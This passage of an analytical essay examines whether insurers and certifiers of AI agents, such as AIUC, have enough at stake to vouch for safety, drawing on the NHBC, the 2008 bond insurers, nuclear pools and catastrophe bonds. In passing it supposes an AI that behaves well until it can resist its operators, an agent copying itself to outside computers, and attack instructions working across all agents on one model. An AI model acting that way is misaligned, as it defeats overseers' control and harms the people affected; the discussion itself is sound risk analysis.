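Suppose AIUC certifies 100 agents for $100,000 a year each, and every maker also buys a $5 million policy for $150,000. Premiums total $15 million, and AIUC earns a 20% commission, or $3 million. The insurer makes a $4 million profit in a normal year, so one extra $5 million claim would eliminate that profit. AIUC knows that one of the agents is unsafe and has a 5% chance of causing such a claim. The table compares AIUC's expected income if it certifies or refuses that agent, excluding certification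 fees from the other 99.

| Arrangement | Certifies the unsafe agent | Refuses it | What pays better |
|---|---|---|---|
| All commission depends on the insurer's profit | $2.95 million | $2.97 million | Refusing |
| One-third of commission depends on it | $3.05 million | $2.97 million | Certifying |
| All commission depends on it, but this maker buys no insurance | $3.07 million | $2.97 million | Certifying |

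In the first row, the founders' argument only just works. If AIUC's contracts protect two-thirds of its commission from losses, as in the second row, the threat to its pay is too weak. In the third row, the contract terms make no difference, because a leak by an uninsured agent costs the partner insurer nothing. Kvist said that the companies that want certificates and those that want insurance "overlap a lot", so presumably some buy only the certificate.

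The threat of losing its partners could be a stronger deterrent. In the second row, certifying the unsafe agent brings in an extra $80,000, so AIUC would refuse if a claim cost it more than another $1.6 million on average. If one large claim raised the chance of insurers leaving by 10 percentage points, AIUC's future business would need to be worth $16 million for the expected loss to reach that amount. A young company with well-known investors could easily be worth more than that.

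This second threat is to AIUC's reputation, just as Kvist said Moody's had its reputation at stake. But the few insurers that rely on AIUC are much better placed to notice and punish a bad selection than the investors who relied on Moody's. They receive every claim on their policies, know who selected the client, and can end the contract. They are more like the lenders who avoid a bank after its loans go bad.

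However, insurers want profitable business from AIUC, which is not quite the same as wanting accurate certificates. Cyber insurers made good profits for years while struggling to tell secure clients from insecure ones. Even if many certificates were wrong, a partner would have no reason to leave AIUC if premiums covered the cost of leaks or if its policies excluded the most expensive ones.

AIUC could answer much of this by publishing how much of its commission depends on losses, whether losses carry over into later years, and how many certified agents have no insurance. It could also pay the first part of each loss itself. Dattani explained that AIUC prefers to leave this to established insurers, which can raise capital more cheaply and spread it over many kinds of risk. That is a sensible way to pay claims, but it leaves AIUC with less to lose.

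Harbor, a rival in San Francisco, plans instead to monitor a company's agents, block dangerous actions and put its own money behind the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). It had just raised $10 million. Two $5 million claims would use that up, even if Harbor spent none of it on salaries or software.

### The investors, and the institute AIUC helps fund

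AIUC's investors also have a stake in its success. Nat Friedman's fund NFDG led its first $15 million round in July 2025, joined by the venture capital firm Emergence, Terrain, and individuals including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). Kvist was an early Anthropic employee, and Dattani said in the interview that Anthropic's deputy head of security was closely involved in shaping the standard. Cosmos Institute's *What Will You Build For* says Cosmos Ventures is another backer.

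These links do not give Anthropic control of AIUC, and anyone writing a standard for AI agents would want advice from people who build AI. But many agents run on Anthropic's models, so a person with a stake in both companies gains when customers trust certified agents. The strength of this incentive depends on the size of the investment. A small holding in AIUC is unlikely to influence someone whose wealth is mainly in Anthropic, though their Anthropic holding also gives them a reason to want customers to trust certified agents.

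Venture capital probably has a stronger influence through what it rewards. In *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, Emergence values AIUC for its potential to become the "adoption layer" for AI agents. Investors will get their return if large companies come to expect the certificate. Accurate certificates would help in the long run, since a scandal could ruin the standard. In the short run, adoption depends on whether agent makers can pass and buyers are impressed, and insured losses may take years to appear.

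The business grew quickly in 2026. When Schellman announced its accreditation in February, it said that more than 60 security leaders from large companies were advising on the standard, and Sensiba later put the number at over 250. Their employers buy AI agents and would suffer from a weak standard, so this form of co-sponsorship gives the advisers a reason to want a strong one. According to Mindgard, UiPath and ElevenLabs also contributed to the standard. Both have since obtained certificates under it.

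The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that helped develop AIUC-1, announced in June 2026 that certified companies could display the AIUC-1 mark in its public registry of secure providers. Each organisation now benefits when people respect the other's list. A retailer that finds the mark in both places may think two bodies have vouched for the agent, although both listings rest on the same tests.

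Neely (2026) reports in *AIUC $40m* that AIUC had raised another $40 million by late September. Neely, who advises companies on AI governance, argues that insurance is becoming the way to hold AI companies accountable and that "the premium becomes the audit". This would require customers to see the premium, which they usually can't. The new money gives AIUC more to lose if the business fails, but it doesn't necessarily add to the money backing a certificate, because shareholders provided it to help the company grow and the partner insurers still pay the claims.

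AIUC has also donated to the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that Miles Brundage co-founded to promote outside audits of frontier AI. AVERI does not carry out audits. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it had raised $7.5 million by its launch in January 2026. Other donors include the grant-maker Coefficient Giving and current and former employees of frontier AI companies. Brundage told Kahn that AIUC donated because it sees the value of audits in checking compliance with the standards it writes.

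AVERI aims to make auditing "effective and universal", as Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI*. AIUC would gain from universal audits whether or not they were effective, because each one could bring in fees and make agents easier to insure. This interest is relevant when AVERI argues that insurers and governments should require audits. But the paper AVERI published at its launch, which set out the four assurance levels, goes against AIUC's interests. It bars audited companies from paying their auditors at the top two levels, which would rule out AIUC's present business model.

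### Britain's National House Building Council

Britain's National House Building Council (NHBC) has combined similar roles for decades, and it pays claims from its own funds. It writes technical standards, inspects homes during construction and insures most new homes in Britain under ten-year warranties. It has also acted as a building control body, deciding whether buildings meet the legal regulations. Builders choose the NHBC and pay the premiums, but they can't easily do without a warranty, because most mortgage lenders insist on one.

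The NHBC has no shareholders, but builders have shared indirectly in its profits through premium refunds for those with good claims records. The Guardian reported in 2017 that these refunds came to millions of pounds a year. They resemble AIUC's contingent commission, except that the money goes to the company being inspected.

Suppose a builder pays £1 million in premiums and gets £200,000 back if claims stay low. The refund gives it a reason to build well, but also a reason to talk buyers out of making claims. If the builder and insurer share the savings, both gain when a valid claim fails. Good building and discouraged claims could both keep the total paid in claims low, so a low total doesn't prove that the homes are sound.

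Other evidence on quality is mixed. In the NHBC's surveys of new owners for the Home Builders Federation, the builders' trade body, the share who would recommend their builder slipped from about 90% in the early 2010s to the mid-80s by 2017, and later recovered. The Competition and Markets Authority's 2024 study of housebuilding found that a growing number of owners were reporting many faults in their new homes. Builders were also short of skilled workers while output was rising, so these trends don't isolate the effect of the NHBC's incentives.

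The NHBC's exposure might do little about everyday faults because of the terms of its warranty. For the first two years, the builder has to put defects right, and the NHBC steps in if the builder fails to. For the next eight, the NHBC pays mainly for serious damage to important parts of the building, such as the foundations or the roof. A badly hung door costs it almost nothing, but it has much more to lose from a structural failure, so one would expect its inspections to be strict about structure.

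Fire safety should have been such a case. In 2018 the NHBC accepted a claim to replace flammable cladding on New Capital Quay, a large development of London flats, so its potential losses were real. Yet the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, which investigated the 2017 fire that killed 72 people in a London tower block, severely criticised the NHBC in its final report in 2024. The NHBC was the country's largest private provider of building control, though it had not inspected Grenfell Tower. The inquiry found that it had failed to keep its building control work free of commercial pressure, and that it had been unwilling to upset its customers by revealing how widely builders were using combustible insulation on tall buildings.

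So the NHBC kept quiet about a danger that could cost it a lot of money. The claims were uncertain and years away, while the builders could switch to a rival warranty provider at any time. The inquiry recommended that the government appoint an independent panel to consider whether anyone with a commercial interest in the process should carry out building control.

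## Correlated portfolios and losses too large to pay

The examples so far have mostly involved one failure at a time, but an insurer that covers many AI agents could face many failures at once. A *correlated portfolio* is a set of endorsed or insured risks that tend to fail together because they share a cause. Since an insurer cannot pay out more than it has, such a portfolio can leave it with far less at stake than it has promised to pay.

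Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies of $10 million each to makers of AI agents. Each maker has a 1% chance per year of a claim for the full amount, and the insurer has $500 million to pay claims, including the year's premiums. On average it faces ten claims a year, or $100 million. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation of annual claims is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) × $10 million, or about $31 million. The insurer runs out of money only if more than 50 claims arrive in one year. That is almost 13 standard deviations above the average, so its clients can count on it to pay.

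Now suppose all 1,000 agents run on one AI model, which has a 1% chance per year of failing and causing every agent to fail. Average claims are still $100 million a year, but they now come from a 1% chance of a $10 billion loss. The insurer could pay only $500 million of that loss before going bankrupt, so its expected cost is only $5 million a year.

| | Independent failures | One shared model |
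|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Average amount the insurer pays | $100 million | $5 million |
| Average amount clients and victims bear | Almost nothing | $95 million |
| What the insurer saves if tests halve the risk | $50 million | $2.5 million |

The insurer therefore has one-twentieth as much financial incentive to check the shared model as it would have if failures were independent. With independent failures, it would spend $10 million on tests that halved the risk, but with a shared model it would save money by skipping them.

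The insurer would not learn its mistake from experience either. With independent failures, a year without claims is almost impossible, so the insurer soon learns whether its estimates were right. With one shared model, it has a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim. If it charged each maker $150,000 a year, it would collect $150 million a year throughout that time and appear to have judged the risk very well.

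In practice, some failures come from the shared model and others from how each maker has set up its agent. Suppose each cause accounts for half of the 1% risk. The insurer can pay for the setup failures, which cost it $50 million a year on average. It can't pay for a failure of the shared model in full, so that risk costs it only a little over $2 million a year on average. The insurer therefore has more than 20 times as much financial reason to check the makers' settings as to check the model, although both cause the same average harm. A retailer that sees the insurer inspecting the makers carefully could wrongly conclude that someone has checked the model too.

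If the insurer sold only 50 policies, it could pay every claim even if the model failed. Its expected cost from a failure would still be $5 million, because its capital determines that figure. The other 950 makers would continue to use the same model without insurance.

### How correlation moves losses to the safest-looking promises

The securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis depended on similar arithmetic. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains it with two bonds that each pay $1 and have a 10% chance of default. A bank pools them and sells two slices. The first-loss slice pays nothing if either bond defaults, and the top slice pays nothing only if both do.

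If the defaults are independent, the top slice has a 1% chance of failing and the first-loss slice a 19% chance. If the two bonds always default together, each slice has a 10% chance of failing. This correlation leaves the pool's average loss unchanged but makes the top slice ten times as risky and the first-loss slice safer.

An insurer with limited capital resembles the owner of the first-loss slice, because it pays the first $500 million and other people bear the rest. This cap on losses also limits what we can conclude from the finding that mortgage pools did better when the sponsor kept a larger first-loss slice. Those sponsors had good reason to check individual borrowers but no reason to worry about whether all the borrowers would default together.

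Coval and colleagues also simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and the correlation between defaults in the same pool was 0.2. They combined the middle slices of the 40 pools into a new pool and divided that pool into slices too. The new middle slice qualified for a AAA rating.

When the correlation rose to 0.6, this slice lost a quarter of its expected payout and its rating fell to C, near the bottom of the scale. The slice was almost as sensitive to the default rate of the original bonds. Raising that rate from 5% to 7.5% barely changed the bonds' own ratings, but it cut the slice's rating from AAA to around BBB. Many of the securities that failed in 2007 and 2008 had this double structure, and lenders had little past data for estimating how subprime mortgages would perform in a downturn.

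### Guarantors that could not pay

Bond insurers had promised to cover some of these losses. They guarantee that investors will receive their interest and principal on time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond Insurers* (2008). The two largest, MBIA and Ambac, had grown by insuring the bonds of American cities and states, which seldom default, and later also guaranteed securities backed by mortgages.

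The bond insurers' capital was tiny compared with the payments they guaranteed. Naked Capitalism's *MBIA, Ambac* (2008) reports that Ambac's guaranteed payments were 143 times its capital and that its annual premium was about 21 cents per $100 guaranteed. Losses of 0.7% of the guaranteed payments would therefore use up all the capital. The ratio somewhat overstates the danger, because the payments were spread over decades and a guarantor normally covers each one only as it falls due.

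In February testimony to Congress, MBIA (2008) said that it had stopped dealing with lower-quality subprime lenders in 2004 and that it insured bonds only where it considered the chance of loss remote. At the time, it was guaranteeing more than $1 trillion of payments with just over 480 staff.

Mortgage defaults soon proved these judgements wrong. MBIA lost $1.9 billion in 2007 and $2.7 billion in 2008, according to HousingWire, and paid $1.4 billion in claims on second mortgages. On a conference call in early 2008, Ambac told investors it expected to pay no more than about $10 million that year on its most disputed mortgage securities. *Ambac and MBIA record heavy Q3 losses* reports that Ambac raised its estimate of future losses on such securities by $2.5 billion in the third quarter alone. The first figure covered only payments due that year, while the second included losses that Ambac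 might not have to pay until much later. Because of this delay, Ambac could point to a clean record of claims when its guarantees were already in trouble.

S&P downgraded the bond insurers Ambac and MBIA in June 2008, when they were guaranteeing a combined $1.179 trillion of debt, according to *Ambac, MBIA finally succumb to S&P downgrade, Moody's to follow suit*. The downgrades also hurt cities that had never issued a mortgage security, because investors had trusted their bonds partly because of the guarantee. A validator can thus link losses that would otherwise be unrelated. If one insurer has endorsed 1,000 AI agents and a single disaster uses up its money, all its other endorsements lose their backing at once.

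The insurance group AIG made similar promises through *credit default swaps*, contracts that pay the holder if a debt defaults. It sold them on more than $500 billion of assets, including $78 billion of CDOs. Many of the contracts also required AIG to hand over cash as the CDOs lost value or as its own credit rating fell. Staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that downgrades of AIG and the bond insurers triggered these demands. By 16 September 2008, AIG had lost about $50 billion on these contracts and on its own mortgage investments. That day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion.

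With the government's help, AIG's customers on the CDO contracts received full value. The rescue may have prevented a wider collapse, but it also left customers who had never asked whether AIG could pay no worse off than those who had. A company that buys insurance for its AI agents has less reason to ask about the insurer's capital if it expects a similar rescue.

### Exposed and mistaken

Limited capital cannot fully explain what AIG did. In August 2007 Joseph Cassano, who ran the division that sold the swaps, told investors that it was hard to imagine "losing $1 in any of those" transactions. If he meant it, giving AIG more capital would not have made the division proportionally more careful.

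In the separating condition, the p that affects a validator's decision is its own estimate of the failure rate. The validator in the earlier example needed more than $4 million at stake before it would refuse a system that failed 10% of the time. If it wrongly believes that the system fails 0.1% of the time, it needs more than $400 million at stake before it would refuse. If it believes that failure is impossible, no amount at stake would make it refuse.

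The banks that made mortgage securities offer a better test of this, because many of them kept large amounts of their own top-rated slices. Erel, Nadauld and Stulz (2012), in *Why Did Holdings of Highly Rated Securitization Tranches Differ So Much*, estimated these holdings at American banks. They were below 0.2% of assets at the typical bank, but 10.7% at Citigroup at the end of 2006, or about $201 billion, including holdings in separate vehicles it sponsored. Banks that created more of the securities also held more of them. Shareholders in the fifth of banks with the largest holdings did about 14% worse during the crisis, after adjusting for the market.

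These slices were the part of the deal that correlation makes riskier, so a bank that kept them had a strong reason to worry about widespread defaults. An earlier version of the paper, *Why Did U.S. Banks Invest in Highly-Rated Securitization Tranches?* (2011), concludes that banks held the slices partly to convince investors that the securities were sound. Citigroup's $201 billion exposure was real, but investors who took it as a sign of the securities' quality would have been wrong.

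Banks may have held these securities for other reasons. A bank that makes securities always has some in stock, and several banks may have been unable to sell theirs when the market turned in 2007. Rules also required banks to hold less capital against top-rated slices than against the underlying loans. Erel and colleagues found no sign that the banks with the largest holdings had worse incentives for top executives or weaker risk management, but they had no pay data for the traders below that level, who may have had different incentives.

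In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) studied how people at roughly that level bought and sold their own homes. They compared 400 mid-level managers who had attended a securitisation industry conference in 2006 with 400 stock analysts and 400 lawyers who did not work on property. A manager who knew that house prices were about to collapse could have sold a home, or at least put off buying another.

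The managers were no more likely than the analysts or lawyers to sell homes between 2004 and 2006. In 2005, managers who already owned a home made about 12 purchases of a second or more expensive home per 100 people, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. The gap between managers and analysts was especially wide in Southern California, where the boom and crash were more extreme than in New York. Over the whole decade, the managers did worse on their home trades than either of the other groups.

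The study is strong evidence that many of these managers believed in the housing market, because they had their own money at stake and knew more than most about mortgages. It is weaker evidence that they believed in the securities they sold, since they were not subprime borrowers and could have expected subprime loans to fail while house prices in their own neighbourhoods held up. Cheng and colleagues could not see all the managers' finances, and some may have bought homes mainly because their bonuses had grown. Being paid to sell mortgage securities may also have made it easier to believe in them.

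The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the greatest losses on CDOs fell on the banks that arranged them, such as Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS, and on guarantors such as AIG, Ambac and MBIA. Because they were so exposed, these companies were sincere in vouching for the securities, but they were still wrong about them.

Insurers do better with rare disasters they have thought about in advance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* compares how insurers fared in the COVID-19 pandemic. Life insurers had long modelled pandemics and came through fairly well. Insurers that cover businesses for lost income took heavy losses, because they had not foreseen long lockdowns and some wrongly thought their policies excluded the resulting losses. Both groups had plenty of money at stake. The paper suggests requiring AI insurers to search systematically for new threats, which might help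 more than requiring additional capital.

### Many companies on a few models

Most AI agents run on models from a few developers, so insurers of AI agents face the same problem as the insurer with 1,000 policies. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims caused by a failure in a widely used model. He called this a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". AI Central's *The coverage gap*, which reports these remarks, links this fear to requests by several large insurers to exclude AI from ordinary policies.

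A shared failure could start, for example, when a developer updates a model and weakens a safeguard for all its customers overnight, or when an attacker finds instructions that work against every agent built on the model. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Estimates of the insured losses range from $400 million to $1.5 billion, and Trout notes that cyber premiums did not rise much afterwards.

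Trout counts this as a sign that insurers had priced such events well. It does show that insurers can survive a correlated failure, but limits and exclusions kept their share of the total harm small, as in earlier cyberattacks. An insurer protected this way will still be able to pay other claims, but it has little reason to check the software that all its clients share.

AIUC has given regulators sensible advice on this problem. In 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators, consulted on how financial companies should adopt AI. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* recommended tracking how many institutions or business lines use the same model, agent platform or data source. It also suggested measuring how much money an agent can move and how quickly, and how long people would need to notice and reverse a mistake.

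The retailer would benefit from the same count for the agents AIUC has certified. If 80 out of 100 run on one model, a partner insurer has a much riskier portfolio than if only ten run on each model. AIUC could publish these numbers without revealing any client's safeguards. The certificates cannot replace them, because even 1,000 careful tests of separate agents do not show how many would fail together.

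Spreading policies across several developers would help less if a common standard left the same gap in every agent. Suppose 1,000 agents run on ten unrelated models, but every agent passed the same tests, which missed one kind of attack. An attacker who discovered the gap could use it against all 1,000. A second validator with different tests would help more in this case than a larger bond, provided it did not copy the first validator's assumptions.

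### When the harm is larger than the validator

A single catastrophe could cause the same difficulty even for an insurer with only one client. Lloyd's estimated in 2023 that a major cyberattack could cost the United States about $1.1 trillion over five years. Another estimate that year put American insurers' losses in a once-in-250-years cyber event at $30 billion. The two estimates describe different events, but they suggest that insurers would cover only a few per cent of the cost of such a disaster.

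A validator can also be judgment-proof, in which case harm beyond what it could pay for does not deter it. If a validator with $5 billion endorses a frontier AI system that then causes $1 trillion of harm, the validator loses all $5 billion, which is 0.5% of the harm.

Suppose a catastrophe would cause $1 trillion in harm, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, and would cost the validator at most $5 billion. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the validator's expected loss is only $500,000. A $5 million inspection that halved the risk would reduce the expected harm by $50 million a year but the validator's expected loss by only $250,000. The validator would make the same choice about the inspection if the catastrophe caused only $5 billion in harm. If the catastrophe destroyed the courts or killed the people who could sue, the validator would lose nothing to liability.

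Economists have noticed one effect in the other direction. Safety spending costs a company less than it seems to if the company is likely to go bankrupt, because it would otherwise have lost that money to its victims. But as Trout notes, citing the legal economist Steven Shavell, this effect shrinks as the harm becomes rarer. If the chance of harm is 1 in 10,000, a dollar spent on safety still costs the validator almost a full dollar.

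The *insurable layer* is the range of losses that private capital can pay. Within it, insurance can partly correct the incentives of a developer that is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages it might owe. A start-up with $50 million has little reason to fear a $500 million claim, but if it has to insure against that claim at a premium that depends on its safeguards, it pays for the risk every year. For losses above the insurable layer, the insurer is judgment-proof too.

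How much this matters depends on whether large and small failures have the same causes. Better protection against hackers might prevent both a $100 million theft and a $1 trillion attack, in which case an insurer that checks for the first also reduces the risk of the second. But the insurer would miss a fault that appears only in a catastrophe, such as a model that behaves well until it has enough power to resist its operators.

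### Nuclear pools and the terrorism backstop

American nuclear power has the best-known arrangement for covering harm too large for any one company to pay for. Electricity companies were unwilling to build reactors without insurance, which insurers would not provide. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required reactor owners to buy insurance, limited their liability, and promised government money for damage above the insured amount. Insurers formed a joint pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers.

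Congress later replaced most of the government's money with payments shared among reactor owners. Each site now carries $500 million of insurance. If an accident at any plant costs more, every reactor owner in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. With about 95 reactors, this raises the total to roughly $16 billion. The law caps liability at that total and leaves further compensation to Congress.

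The shared assessment gives every owner a reason to care about the others' safety, but only a modest one. If joint inspections reduced the yearly chance of a very serious accident by a tenth of a percentage point, they would save the owners about $16 million a year in total, or about $166,000 per reactor. No single owner would pay to inspect every reactor, so the owners need a common body to do it. The industry created one, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Owners also feared that another accident would turn the public and regulators against all of them, and this fear probably mattered more than the assessment.

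The insurers seem to have judged the risk fairly well. Their premiums implied that they expected serious core damage about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation, according to a 1981 study that Trout cites. A government-commissioned report in 1975 had put it at once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found a rate closer to the insurers' estimate. However, the 1981 study came two years after Three Mile Island, so the insurers may have learned from an accident that happened after the government's report. Premiums also include a margin for uncertainty, which makes the implied risk look higher.

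Even $16 billion would cover little of the worst case. In 2016 Japan's government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at 21.5 trillion yen, or about $190 billion, nearly 12 times as much. In a similar pool for AI with only five frontier developers, each would have to promise more than $3 billion to reach the same total. A disaster serious enough to trigger the assessment could also cut off the investment that some of them would need to pay it.

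Governments can instead take most of the loss themselves. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers typically covered terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. This was another mistake shared by companies with a great deal at stake. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Many then excluded terrorism or charged far more to cover it. Chicago's O'Hare Airport had to pay more than 275 times as much per dollar of cover.

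Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. Under the terms Congress set in 2019, an insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of its yearly premiums in the affected lines of business. Once the industry's total losses pass $200 million, the government pays 80% of each insurer's losses above its deductible. The programme does not cover industry losses beyond $100 billion a year. An insurer with $1 billion of relevant premiums and $1 billion of terrorism claims would pay its $200 million deductible and $160 million of the rest. The government would pay the other $640 million, though it can recover some or all of that later through a charge on policyholders.

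This *backstop* persuaded insurers to offer cover again, but it reduces what each insurer has at stake, and the government charges nothing for it in advance. The weaker incentive to prevent losses may be tolerable for terrorism, since an insurer can do little to stop an attack, but an AI developer has much more control over whether its system causes a disaster. Trout therefore suggests that a backstop for AI could charge developers according to their risk. For a 1 in 10,000 chance of $1 trillion in harm, the yearly charge would be close to $100 million. If the true chance were 1 in 1,000, the right charge would be ten times as high, and nobody yet knows how to determine which estimate is correct.

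### Catastrophe bonds

Investors have far more money than insurers. Insurers call pandemics uninsurable because the losses would be worldwide and highly correlated, and *Insuring the Uninsurable* (2022) proposes selling part of that risk to investors through *catastrophe bonds*. Buyers of these bonds put in their money at the start and earn a high rate of interest, but if a specified disaster occurs, their money goes to pay for the damage.

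*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, January 2026) proposed the same for AI. Each developer would pay interest at a rate that depended partly on an independent index of its safety practices. Reti and Weil guess that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year and would demand total interest of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their payments would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

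The bond would avoid AIG's problem of promising payments it could not make, because the money would already be in a separate account. *Catastrophe Bonds, Reinsurance, and the Optimal Collateralization of Risk-Transfer* (Lakdawalla and Zanjani, 2012) finds that such bonds can be especially useful to the clients who would suffer most from an insurer's bankruptcy. The interest rate would also be public, unlike most insurance premiums, but it would be hard to interpret. Investors in past catastrophe bonds earned roughly two to five times their expected losses on top of those losses, and Reti and Weil expect four to six times for AI. A 12% rate could therefore mean expected losses of 1.7% to 4% a year.

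Investors like ordinary catastrophe bonds because an earthquake seldom coincides with a fall in the stock market. An AI disaster probably would coincide with one, as Reti and Weil acknowledge. That would make their bonds resemble the top slices of mortgage pools, whose failures came mostly when the whole economy was in trouble. *Economic Catastrophe Bonds* (2009), also by Coval and colleagues, argues that investors who look only at average losses tend to overlook this danger. If investors in AI bonds made the same mistake, the interest rate would make AI look safer than it is.

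Reti and Weil suggest that buyers could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. This might attract more money, but it would also reduce their exposure. An investor who would lose $10 million on the bond and gain $8 million on the shares has only $2 million at stake, and so has less reason to study the developer's safeguards.

If the bond's trigger is a court award of damages, victims may wait years for their money. If the trigger is industry-wide AI losses passing a threshold, they get it sooner, but a careless developer shares the cost of its accident with careful ones. The safety index is supposed to correct this by making careless developers pay more. Investors would then depend on whoever compiles the index, much as buyers of mortgage securities depended on the rating agencies.

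Even $5 billion of bonds would cover only 0.5% of a $1 trillion harm. The bonds might be most useful for their interest rate. Reti and Weil point out that a lack of buyers at a plausible price would suggest the risk was higher than developers had assumed. It could also mean that investors did not understand the contract.

### A mutual insurer, and damages for near misses

Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer that the frontier developers would own together. Each developer would have to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, and could not meet the requirement by insuring itself through a subsidiary. Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of such cover at 6% to 10% of the limit per year. At that rate, $2 billion of cover would cost each developer $120 million to $200 million a year. Trout doubts that ordinary insurers would offer much more than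 $500 million, so the requirement would push developers to form the mutual. If they did not, the government could threaten to make insurers form a joint pool, which would probably charge more.

The developers have a reason to monitor one another, and they also employ most of the people who understand the technology. Trout suggests that they lend some of those engineers to the insurer. This would add to the insurer's limited expertise, but it could also make the insurer more likely to share the developers' mistakes. Frontier developers hire from the same small group of researchers and use similar training methods. If they all misunderstood the same danger, an insurer staffed by their engineers would probably misunderstand it too.

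A mutual with five members would also have a very concentrated portfolio. Five simultaneous failures at $2 billion each would cost $10 billion, and the members would have to find the money just as their own businesses were in trouble. $2 billion is also only 0.2% of the harm from a single $1 trillion catastrophe. Trout argues that this gap matters less than it seems, because companies and insurers probably do not take much more care once damages pass some level. That is plausible if $2 billion is already enough to pay for the best available precautions. But if the annual chance of a $2 billion loss is 1 in 10,000, its expected cost is only $200,000 a year, which would not pay for one serious audit.

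Weil has proposed making developers pay before a catastrophe happens. If an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a disaster, the court would add *punitive damages*, a payment beyond the victim's loss, for the risk the developer took. This might apply to an agent that copies itself to outside computers and does $10 million of damage before its operators stop it.

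In the earlier example, the expected harm that a company with $5 billion could not pay for is about $99.5 million a year. Suppose the company has a 10% chance each year of a near miss that a court would recognise. Damages of $995 million per near miss would bring its expected cost up to the full expected harm, and it could afford to pay them. If that chance were only 1%, the damages would have to be $9.95 billion, which is more than the company could pay. The proposal therefore works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes.

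American law would also have to change. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that they should rarely exceed nine times the victim's actual loss. Here they would be almost 100 times that loss. A judge or jury would have to estimate how close the system came to a disaster that has never happened, probably with the help of experts who disagreed. If nobody was harmed, there might also be nobody who could sue.

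A validator would share this earlier exposure only if it insured the damages or had agreed to pay part of them, and some American states do not allow insurance for punitive damages. A validator that did share it would have a reason to look for dangerous behaviour long before a catastrophe, but also to keep quiet about any near miss it found, because each one could cost it and its client a lot of money. The proposal would therefore need someone else to find and report near misses.

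## Whether the insured loss matches the safety claim

An insurer's exposure supports a safety claim only if the insurer would have to pay when that claim proved false. For example, the maker of a retailer's AI agent might claim that the agent will not leak customer records. If the maker's policy covers wrong answers but not leaks, the insurer pays nothing if records leak, even if the certificate of insurance shows a $5 million limit.

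### The terms to compare with the claim

The *trigger* is the event that obliges the insurer to pay. It might be a lawsuit, a break-in, a false answer or a missed accuracy target. A policy that pays only after a "security failure" might not pay if the agent sent one customer's records to another, because there was no attack. The insurer Chubb advises buyers to check what counts as a security failure when AI is one of the causes.

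A customer also needs to know whose losses the policy covers. *First-party* cover pays for the policyholder's own losses, such as the cost of repairing its systems. *Third-party* cover pays people who have a claim against the policyholder. If the maker has only first-party cover, its insurer has no duty to pay the people whose records leaked.

A policy's limit and exclusions cap what the insurer can lose, but the policy may also have a *sublimit*, a lower cap on one kind of loss. If a $5 million cyber policy pays at most $250,000 for losses caused by AI, only the $250,000 is relevant to a safety claim about an AI agent.

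The policy period matters because victims may discover a leak long after it happened. An *occurrence* policy pays for harm that happens while the policy is in force, whenever the victims claim. A *claims-made* policy pays only if they claim while it is in force. Suppose the agent leaks records in 2027, the maker drops its insurance in 2028 and the victims sue in 2029. An insurer that sold the maker an occurrence policy for 2027 has to pay, but one that sold it a claims-made policy for that year does not.

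Finally, under a liability policy, victims must prove what the policyholder owes them, and a contract can limit that to a small amount. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report by the think tank CSIS, OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. If the maker of the retailer's agent used the same terms and charged $120,000 a year, it would owe the retailer at most $120,000 for an $8 million leak. That is less than the policy's $250,000 deductible, so the insurer would pay nothing towards the retailer's claim. The retailer's customers might still be able to sue the maker, since they signed no contract with it.

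### What current policies would pay for

Insurers advertise their AI policies more freely than they publish the contracts, so the descriptions below rely on public material and could omit conditions that would matter in a dispute. Leung and colleagues also worked from public material when they compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions.

The policy that most closely matches a claim is aiSure, which the German reinsurer Munich Re has offered since 2018 to insure the performance of AI systems. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that its staff examine how the client builds and updates a model, then use past results to estimate how likely it is to underperform. Better models get lower premiums. In one version, an AI company promises its customers a level of performance, and Munich Re compensates them if the system falls short, without anyone having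 to prove negligence.

A performance guarantee covers only the metric written into it. Suppose the maker guarantees that 95% of the agent's answers will be correct, and the agent answers 100,000 questions a year. It could give 5,000 wrong answers without triggering a payout, even if one of those answers was to mix two cleaning products that together give off poisonous gas. Munich Re gives the example of a guarantee that a model will catch every fraudulent payment. A model that blocked all payments, including honest ones, would also meet that guarantee.

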